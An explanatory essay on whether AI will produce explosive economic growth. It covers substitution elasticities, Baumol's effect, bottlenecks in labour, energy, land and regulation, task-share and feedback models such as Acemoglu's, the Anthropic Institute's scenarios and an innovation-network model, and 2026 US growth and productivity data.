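If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, output has no ceiling, because enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, the tasks that AI does not speed up always limit output, though the limit can be so high that it hardly matters.

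The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which give values from 0.3 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, which also include firms automating tasks in response to high wages. But the estimates come from fairly small changes in wages and prices. Nobody has seen how production would change if half of all tasks became almost free, and firms might find ways to need much less of the other half.

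### Why spending moves to the slow tasks

When an elasticity is below 1, the price of the plentiful thing falls faster than its quantity rises, so people spend a growing share of their money on the scarce one. This is called Baumol's effect, after the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes four musicians as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. The musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

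In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, making half of all tasks 100 times as productive cuts their share of spending from 50 percent to 1 percent. Further improvements in those tasks then add almost nothing to output, so growth falls towards the rate at which the other tasks improve. If one half improves by 20 percent a year and the other by 1 percent, output grows by about 10 percent in the first year, 3.5 percent in the eleventh and 1.5 percent in the twenty-first.

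American farms once employed about 40 percent of the workforce and now employ less than 2 percent. They produce far more food than before, but people spent most of the savings on other things. Farming is now such a small part of the economy that doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP.

Arithmetic is a more extreme case, already billions of times more plentiful than when people did it by hand. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but American output has only about quadrupled since then. Jones and Tonetti also found that the share of business income going to the owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. They take this as evidence that the elasticity is below 1.

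It is weaker evidence for a low ceiling. If the elasticity were 0.5 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a thousandfold increase in computing since 2000 would have cut their share of income to less than a hundredth of 1 percent. Their share actually fell by less than a third. Either the elasticity is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti think, or computers kept taking over new tasks, such as selling books and giving directions. The second explanation is very plausible, and it suggests the value of AI will depend more on how many kinds of work it can do than on how well it does any of them.

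### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treating AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. In their model, the tasks left to people can limit growth however good the machines get, but growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

Charles Jones calls the tasks that limit output weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

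Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. If AI did everything software now does, output would rise by about 2 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and by less with their preferred 0.3. They then suppose that AI does half of all human work, worth a third of output. Output then rises by only 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, rises by 50 percent at 0.5, and more than triples at 0.75.

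The 18 percent gain is for the case where the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the jobs that AI couldn't do and doubled the workforce there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. That is still small for infinite productivity, but it would add to any other growth in the economy.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is more encouraging about AI. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra workers and machines explain). Better machines mattered mostly because they took over more tasks. This estimate depends on how fast automation happened, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to research when firms automated each task on a long list. If automation had happened half as fast, their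 evidence would no longer show that machines improved noticeably faster than people.

They also consider what happens if 5 percent of tasks always need a person. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and nobody changes jobs, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold. After that, output per person grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 percent.

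### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas make the most detailed recent case that growth will stay below 10 percent a year. They think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

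They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent. This is a useful way to check what a growth rate implies, but it doesn't show which future is more likely.

Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth from AI, but they argue that such models assume five things, all of which would have to be true: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on what AI produces, somebody buys the extra output and firms invest to make it, cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain, and automated research makes technology improve explosively. They point out that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario. In that scenario,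 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*).

If double-digit growth requires all five conditions, it looks unlikely even if each is fairly probable. If each has a 70 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 17 percent. The actual chance would be higher because the conditions are connected, since AI good enough to automate research would probably automate much else too. Fast growth also doesn't strictly require explosive technological progress, because machines that replace people completely can produce it through reinvestment alone.

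Moll and a partner have backed his view by betting $240,000 against $60,000 that American output per person, measured from its previous peak, will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

### Physical work, energy and land

Much of the economy's work has to be done in person, which a language model can't do. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. The other 54 percent of wages went to jobs that need someone to be there at least some of the time. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These jobs are hard for robots partly because every building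 and patient is different.

AI could still speed up parts of such jobs. A nurse who no longer has to write reports can see more patients, but the gain stops once AI does all the paperwork.

Firms already face energy limits. The IMF (2026) calls electricity generation and grid capacity critical for the whole economy and warns that shortages could delay the spread of AI and keep inflation higher. This warning is about the near future and includes no estimate of the lost output.

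The formula shows why even a cheap input can limit output. Americans spend a little under 2 percent of output on electricity. With an elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited free supply would raise output by less than 1 percent. But if the supply stopped growing while everything else increased tenfold, output would rise only 4.9-fold, and it could never rise more than about 5.3-fold however much everything else grew. The supply will keep growing, and Binder expects it to double in about four years in a fully automated economy. That pace would slow an explosion much more than it would slow growth of 5 percent.

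Land is especially hard to expand. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found in 2017 that rising land prices explain about 80 percent of the increase in house prices in rich countries since the Second World War. This fits Baumol's effect, since building materials became easier to produce while sites near good jobs stayed scarce. The finding doesn't show that land will soon limit total output, because factories and solar farms can go where land is cheap. Trammell and Korinek's model allows fast growth despite scarce land, but it keeps the landowners' share of income fixed. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, that share would rise as everything else became plentiful.

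### Laws and slow adoption

Governments and workers can keep people doing a task that a machine could do. Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation among nine objections to explosive growth, and Cunningham and colleagues think political and legal limits could slow the use of AI substantially, even if AI research accelerates. The contract that covers dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts until 2030, for example, forbids fully automated terminals, though ports in China and the Netherlands have run highly automated ones for years.

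A rule like that affects one industry, but an industry that others depend on can hold them all back. If factories made ten times as many goods but ports could load only twice as many, most of the extra exports would stay in warehouses.

Firms also change slowly, even when nobody stops them. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. To gain much from electricity, owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine, and many waited until the old equipment wore out. An economist quoted in InvestorDaily says the benefits of such technologies can take decades to arrive and their early effect on growth can be negative. He explains that each year's investment is only a small part of all the equipment a country owns. American equipment and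 buildings are worth about 2.4 years of output, so replacing them all would take 12 years if the country invested 20 percent of its output each year.

That comparison is too pessimistic for office work, though it fits robots and factories much better. An office can start using an AI system through computers it already has and get better versions without on-site installation. But most firms still have to change who does what and who is responsible for mistakes, which may partly explain why so few executives have seen any effect on productivity.

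### What people buy, and whether they can pay for it

People value some services because a person provides them, and even perfect automation can't speed these up. Live concerts are an example, and for many people so are therapy and childcare. *What will be scarce?* calls such services the relational sector and predicts that spending will shift to them as other goods get cheaper, just as it once shifted from food to manufactured goods and services.

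The effect on growth depends on what share of their money people spend on the relational sector. Suppose that sector grows by 1 percent a year. If it takes half of all spending, the rest of the economy has to grow by 19 percent a year for the whole economy to grow by 10 percent. If it takes 90 percent, the rest has to grow by 91 percent. Nobody knows how far spending would shift. People used to say they wanted a human bank teller, but most now use a machine or a phone.

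*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses an older worry, made popular by the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford, that if AI takes most jobs, people will lose the wages they use to buy what AI produces. But the money from every sale still goes to somebody. If it goes to the owners of AI companies instead of workers, the owners can spend it or invest it in more chips and robots, and output can keep growing, though incomes would be very unequal. Output would shrink only if the owners did neither and governments failed to respond. A milder and more convincing worry is that firms may not build new factories if they can't tell who their customers will be in ten years.

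Cyberattacks have so far cost too little to affect growth. The US government put the damage from NotPetya, a Russian attack that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of world output that year. Jones argues that weak links could make future attacks much worse. If every firm needs the payment system, someone who uses AI to shut down that one system can stop the whole economy. The harm from AI could therefore come sooner because of the same dependence that delays its benefits.

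### When AI races ahead in tasks that are easy to check

AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check its work. Developers can run a program against tests or put a proof through a proof checker, so they can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward the right answers. They can't do this with lesson plans whose effects on pupils take years to appear.

The narrow capability that speeds up AI research could therefore improve much faster than the broad capability that the rest of the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when broad capability accelerates too. Suppose a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly improvement in algorithms by 1.2 percent, so that AI research speeds up by itself. Suppose the same gain also makes broad capability 0.3 percent less responsive to further gains, for instance because practical work needs data that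 better algorithms can't supply. Broad capability would accelerate only if 1.2 minus 0.3 were more than 1, but it is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 15 percent and lowers the growth rate of broad capability by about 7 percent.

Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the second. Cunningham and colleagues find the outcome plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The outcome is also consistent with the record so far, in which AI agents can produce major mathematical proofs but still fail at most ordinary freelance projects.

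If AI became near-perfect at programming and mathematics, the direct effect on output would be small, since software is about 2 percent of the economy and mathematics far less. But those shares cover only what software and mathematics do now. If better programming let engineers write the control software for robots that can lay bricks, software would take over part of the construction industry, and the gain would be much larger than 2 percent. That depends on whether a lack of good code is what keeps robots from laying bricks. If they mainly need practice with real bricks in bad weather, better code won't help much.

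AI also can't speed up every step of research in other fields. Even a better drug candidate has to go through trials that follow patients for months or years, because it can take that long to see whether a slow disease comes back after treatment.

### Ways around the limits

AI keeps increasing the automated share of the economy, but arguments that weak links limit output usually hold that share fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and no workers move to other tasks, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output tenfold and automating 99 percent raises it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks automated.

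Growth depends on how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share fell from 28 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2023. At that pace, it halves about every 41 years. Suppose machines do the automated tasks so cheaply that those tasks never limit output, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 10 percent a year would then require the human share to halve about every ten years, four times as fast as it has since 2000. If the share halved every five years, output would grow by about 22 percent a year. If displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks, even 10 percent growth would require the share to halve about every three years.

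So the two sides can agree on the formula and still expect very different growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to a talk by Jones, expects robots as capable as people around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones presented. Epoch AI reports that its model gives 12 percent growth once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, even if no worker changes tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies to Jones and Tonetti that digital workers could relieve the shortage that slow-growing human labour creates. This is right for tasks that digital workers can do but not for the rest, and the two sides disagree about how many tasks digital workers can't do.

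Robots would remove the largest group of weak links, because a robot that can build houses can also build power stations and more robots. Binder's estimate that physical output could double about once a year assumes robots with these abilities. If useful robots arrive decades after useful office AI, growth could slow in between as displaced office workers compete for the remaining physical jobs.

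Baumol's effect also gives investors a strong reason to improve whatever is slowest. When the slow half of the economy takes 99 percent of spending, a 1 percent improvement there is worth 99 times as much as a 1 percent improvement in the fast half. Companies would assign their best engineers and their AI systems to it. Steam and electricity drew investment in the same way, though the process still took decades.

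Rules can also change when the returns are high. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, while the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. In *The Great Inflection?*, Asterisk's debate on explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries that were catching up with richer ones. China grew about 10 percent a year for three decades, so slow permits and old factories don't always prevent such growth. But China could copy methods that already worked elsewhere, and it had hundreds of millions of farm workers to move into factories.

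High profits don't always lead governments to relax rules. Building in San Francisco has been extremely profitable for decades, but the city still approves few new homes because many residents don't want them. Governments seem more likely to relax rules when they fear a rival country will get ahead, as with chips, than when their own voters would lose from the change.

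## Growth models with and without feedback

The results of published models of AI and growth range from a productivity gain of less than 1 percent in ten years to a singularity within six years. The models differ most in whether they include feedback, where the gains from AI produce more and better AI.

### Adding up the savings

The simplest models have no feedback. If a task accounts for 10 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy saves about 2 percent. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, adds up such savings over all the tasks AI could affect:

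productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and machines explain. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence, and estimate a productivity gain about ten times as large. The table shows both sets of inputs, as collected in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

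| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's never differ by more than a factor of three on any one input, but the differences multiply. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 20 percent for the share of tasks exposed to AI and changed nothing else, their estimated gain would have been 2.3 percent.

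Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision and the 27 percent from early trials of chatbots in writing and customer service. Neither number reflects agents that can work for hours on their own, so both are probably too low by now. Later estimates are closer to Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 percentage points a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up the gains across 65 American industries and gets up to 0.9 points a year. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technological revolutions and got 0.8 to 1.3 points.

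None of these estimates can produce lasting acceleration, whatever the inputs, because the gain ends once AI has spread to all the tasks it can do. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu leaves out research, which could matter more than everything he counts. It argues that productivity growth could double just because more fields of science learned to make discoveries with large amounts of computing. If growth doubled from 1 to 2 percent a year, productivity after ten years would be about 10 percent higher than otherwise, or about 15 times Acemoglu's figure. The doubling is a guess, but the formula could not account for it even if it is right.

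### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and three co-authors, adds a little feedback to the same formula. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026, and Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper models. Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory are Anthropic economists, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Charles Jones is the Stanford economist who argues that weak links will slow growth. Acemoglu, Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

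The model separates workers in cognitive occupations from all other workers, and AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations. These include management, professional, sales and office jobs, and employ 62 percent of American workers. For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose how many tasks AI can do by 2030, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity each time, and how often it does the task alone instead of helping a worker. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

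| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results in 2030, compared with no AI** | | | |
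| Productivity | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Equipment, buildings and other capital | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| Output growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

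(The growth rates are logarithmic, so 15.4 percent is an ordinary increase of 16.6 percent.)

The productivity results come almost entirely from the task-share formula. In the extreme scenario, the formula multiplies labour's 60 percent share, the 50 percent of tasks affected, the 60 percent rate of use and a logarithmic gain of 0.8. The result is 14.4 percent, close to the full model's 13.4 percent.

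All three scenarios also start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030 this share grows about 3-fold in the modest scenario, 9-fold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme. The 15 percent growth rate therefore comes mainly from assuming that AI spreads very fast.

Growth of 15 percent is half of what counts as explosive growth, and it would not last in this model, because AI can never do more than the 62 percent of tasks that are cognitive. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises by 13 percentage points in 2029. If the scenario's curves are extended past 2030, the share rises by 9 points in 2031 and little more than 1 point in 2034. Growth would have to slow unless robots took over physical work, which the model leaves out. Korinek and colleagues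 stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

The inputs are also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, such as bookkeeping, negotiating a contract and running a small online business. They also asked about use, productivity and job searches. Running people's answers through the model gave median output growth of 5.3 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Among people in cognitive occupations, though, answers about the eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, while the median worker expected it to be able to do tasks that fill only 27 percent of their own hours. If 27 percent is right, AI would affect about 17 percent of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

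### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

The Anthropic model does include a research loop. It assumes that research's share of output rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI, so if AI makes the economy larger, the research budget is larger by the same percentage. In the extreme scenario, this raises the yearly growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI.

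One reason is that the loop runs for only a few years. If the larger budget continued indefinitely, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger. Another reason is the return to research, which Korinek and colleagues set at about 0.35, based on what Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues also assume that AI helps scientists only as much as it helps the average business, and that new ideas don't improve AI.

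Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model doesn't calculate whether that would happen. Instead, Korinek and colleagues assume the large gains on each task that self-improvement would produce. They expect their estimate of the research effect to be a lower bound.

More than one outside reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Korinek and colleagues have not resolved these criticisms, but critics can change an input to the model and see how much the results change.

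### Where the extra machines come from

Output rises much more than productivity in these scenarios because an automated task needs machines. When AI takes over an accountant's work, the firm stops paying a salary and starts paying for chips, data centres and electricity. In the extreme scenario, productivity rises by 13 percent, and most of the remaining increase in output comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger.

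Someone has to pay for that capital. The model assumes that a 1 percent rise in what owners earn from renting out machines brings forth 3 percent more of them. This elasticity of 3 matters a great deal in the extreme scenario:

| Response of capital to a 1% higher rental rate | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% |
| 3% | +32% | +10% |
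| 6% | +37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% |

Wages depend on the supply of machines even more than output does. When machines are scarce, their owners collect most of the gain, and workers who lose tasks to AI don't get enough new equipment to offset the loss.

An elasticity of 3 looks optimistic for so short a period. The model's capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so making it 56 percent larger takes about two years of output on top of ordinary investment. Spread evenly between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, that is more than half of each year's output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticity is higher than past saving rates would support over five years, but they defend it by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing, which investors around the world can pay for and builders can finish in a year or two. Even so, the country would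 have to borrow enormous amounts or consume far less. Even with an elasticity of 1, the extra capital would cost more than a year of output.

In this model, investment responds to how profitable machines are, but the extra machines don't make AI better. In a model with stronger feedback, extra output would pay for more computing, and the AI running on it would help design the next generation of chips and software.

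### Research sectors that speed one another up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes that step. Korinek is also a co-author, though he did the research at the University of Virginia, from which he is now on leave. His co-authors are Tom Davidson of Forethought, Basil Halperin of MIT and Thomas Houlden of Columbia.

Davidson and colleagues' model has several research sectors, and progress in one raises the productivity of research in the others. Better software and better chips each allow more AI workers, which then do more research on software and chips. They call this the technological loop. In their longer economic loop, extra output pays for more chips and research.

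In the research equation for a single sector, progress accelerates if each improvement leads to a larger one. With several sectors, the test must also include the effects of each sector on the others. Suppose the return to research is 1.2 for software and 5 for chips, AI does half of software research and 14 percent of chip research, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Improving either technology by 1 percent allows 1 percent more AI workers. That raises software research effort by 0.5 percent, which eventually improves software by 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6 percent. It also raises chip research effort by 0.14 percent, which eventually improves chips by 0.14 × 5, or 0.7 percent.

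| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Further improvement in software | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Further improvement in chips | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The four numbers form a matrix, and growth becomes superexponential if its largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a balanced set of improvements multiplies on each pass through the loops. If software improves by 6 percent and chips by 7 percent, there are about 13 percent more AI workers. Software then improves by a further 0.6 × 13, or 7.8 percent, and chips by 0.7 × 13, or 9.1 percent. Both improvements are 1.3 times as large as before, so the eigenvalue is 1.3 and progress accelerates.

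Neither sector could do this alone. Each improvement in software would lead to another only 0.6 times as large, and each improvement in chips to another only 0.7 times as large, so progress in both would fade.

The economic loop adds to the total. If AI also did 10 percent of the work of producing goods and services, 1 percent more AI workers would raise output by 0.1 percent once the stock of ordinary machines had grown to match. The extra output would pay for 0.1 percent more chips, and the factor would rise from 1.3 to 1.4.

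### How much work AI would have to do

In this simple version, each kind of work adds separately to the strength of the feedback. If AI did all the work, chip research would contribute 5, software research 1.2, and producing goods and services 1. Research in the rest of the economy would contribute about 0.5, because its return of 0.32 counts for more once businesses have added machines to match their higher productivity. These add up to 7.7. If AI did the same share of every kind of work, that share would have to exceed 1 ÷ 7.7, or 13 percent, for growth to become superexponential.

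Davidson and colleagues also report a threshold of 13 percent. In their full model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward superexponential growth as automating one in ordinary production, compared with five times in the simple version.

Growth also rises steeply as the share of tasks automated approaches the threshold. They find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate. With the simple version's numbers, 8 percent gives a feedback strength of about 0.6. Each improvement then leads to others worth 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and so on times the original, for a total of about 2.6 times the original, including the original itself. At 12 percent the total is about 14 times the original, and above 13 percent it has no limit.

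The table shows how the threshold changes in the simple version.

| Change in assumptions | Share of all work AI must do for growth to keep accelerating |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Spending on chips stays fixed as output grows | 16% |
| The return to chip research is 3, not 5 | 17% |
| Research doesn't improve chips | 37% |
| Research improves neither chips nor software | 65% |

Removing the economic loop by holding spending on chips constant raises the threshold only from 13 to 16 percent, because better chips and software can multiply AI workers without a bigger budget. Chip research affects the threshold far more. With Forethought's lower return of 3 for chips, the threshold is still 17 percent, but if expensive machinery completely limited chip research, AI would have to do more than a third of all work.

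### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output reaches a singularity within six years.

Those six years begin once AI does all software research. AI is still far from doing that, so this is not a forecast for 2032.

In the simple version, software research contributes 1.2 to the feedback strength, and 5 percent automation elsewhere adds 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.3, for a total of 1.5. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1, so the extra 0.3 lowers the return needed from software research from 1 to about 0.7. Estimates of that return run from 0.4 to 3.6, so a little automation elsewhere makes acceleration more likely but not certain.

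The date is much less certain than the direction. Davidson and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. In the single-sector research equation, if β is 0.5 and efficiency initially triples each year, a return of 1.5 leads to a singularity after about 3.6 years, but a return of 1.05 takes about 36 years. Because each model generation takes time, the singularity is better read as several years of very fast acceleration, if the other assumptions hold.

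The most doubtful assumption is that there are no bottlenecks. The 13 percent threshold and the six-year calculation both assume this by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1. With that elasticity, if AI does 20 percent of a sector's tasks, 1 percent more AI workers raises the sector's effort by 0.2 percent, however many AI workers it already has.

With an elasticity of 0.5, that figure falls as AI becomes plentiful. If each task AI does gets 100 times as much work as each task left to people, one percent more AI workers raises effort by only 0.0025 percent, and the feedback practically stops. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but they argue that AI keeps taking over new tasks, and that growth can still explode if this happens fast enough.

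To keep the feedback at the 13 percent threshold with an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to do 60 percent of tasks by the time each of its tasks got 10 times as much work as a human one, 94 percent at 100 times, and more than 99 percent at 1,000 times. The number of AI workers can grow very quickly, so AI would have to learn the last human tasks quickly too. In software research, AI may come close to doing all the tasks, since nearly all of the work happens on computers. Chip factories, farms and hospitals have many more physical tasks.

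### The assumptions that make the difference

| | Task-share formula | Anthropic Institute scenarios | Innovation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI improves | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | Through research that AI helps to do |
| Separate chip and software research | No | No | Yes |
| Extra output buys more computing | No | Only as part of capital in general | Yes |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Plays no part for small savings | 0.5 | 1 in the main results |
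| Period | 10 years | To 2030 | No fixed end |
| Result | Productivity up 0.7 to 6.8% | Output up 1.6 to 32%, growth of up to 15% | Singularity possible |

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the Anthropic scenarios comes from how much work AI does and how much it saves on each task. Acemoglu assumes that businesses will use AI for 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks after ten years, close to the modest scenario's 4 percent in 2030. Raising the share to 30 percent and using the extreme scenario's larger gains per task multiplies the productivity gain by about 20. Plentiful capital then more than doubles the effect on output.

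Those inputs don't explain why the innovation-network model can reach a singularity and the Anthropic model can't. In the extreme scenario AI does 30 percent of all work, more than twice the 13 percent threshold, yet there is no singularity. The lower elasticity of substitution is only part of the reason. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the extreme scenario's productivity gains, the tasks that AI does alone would still account for about a fifth of all spending on work, which is above the threshold even with a return of 3 for chips.

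The main reason is the choice of research sectors. The Anthropic model has a single stock of ideas, which is hard to enlarge and never improves AI. Without better chips and software, the simple version's threshold is 65 percent, slightly more than all the cognitive work in the economy. The elasticity becomes decisive later, when AI workers are so plentiful that the remaining human tasks account for most of the spending.

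## What growth data, markets and forecasters say

If AI were already speeding up the economy, output and productivity should be rising faster than before. The latest American figures are strong, but the country has grown this fast before without AI.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US output figures. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so output actually rose about 1.1 percent over those three months.

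Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. U.S. growth was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 but only 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The first estimate for the latest quarter was 3.4 percent, according to Political Wire (2026), which quotes the same article. Growth reached about 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, and *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, attributes about one percentage point of that to the spread of broadband.

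Productivity is the better measure of whether AI is helping people produce more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, up from a first estimate of 2.1 percent. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. AI can't explain all of the improvement, because the period since 2019 began three years before ChatGPT came out.

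Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year, so there is no sign yet of the automated factories that a rapid industrial expansion would need. Labour's share of business output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Machines that replace workers would lower that share, but so would anything else that raised profits faster than wages.

### Building AI and using it

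Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it productively. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a Business Today report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026.

How much of that spending raises American output depends on where the equipment is made. If a $100 million data centre contains $60 million of imported chips, only the other $40 million adds to American output. The chips add to output in the countries that make them. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October that AI spending was keeping world growth near 3 percent and that Asian hardware makers were gaining most (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*).

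Building data centres also raises growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If companies spend $1 trillion on them this year and again next year, the second trillion adds nothing to next year's growth. For AI investment to keep contributing 1.39 points a year in an economy growing by 3 percent, its share of output would have to rise by about 11 percentage points over a decade. A lasting acceleration therefore has to come from using the data centres.

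Most firms have noticed little benefit from AI so far. The economist Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but large majorities reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percent a year. The survey was done too early to reflect most of what AI agents can now do, and executives may not notice a small gain among everything else that affects their firms.

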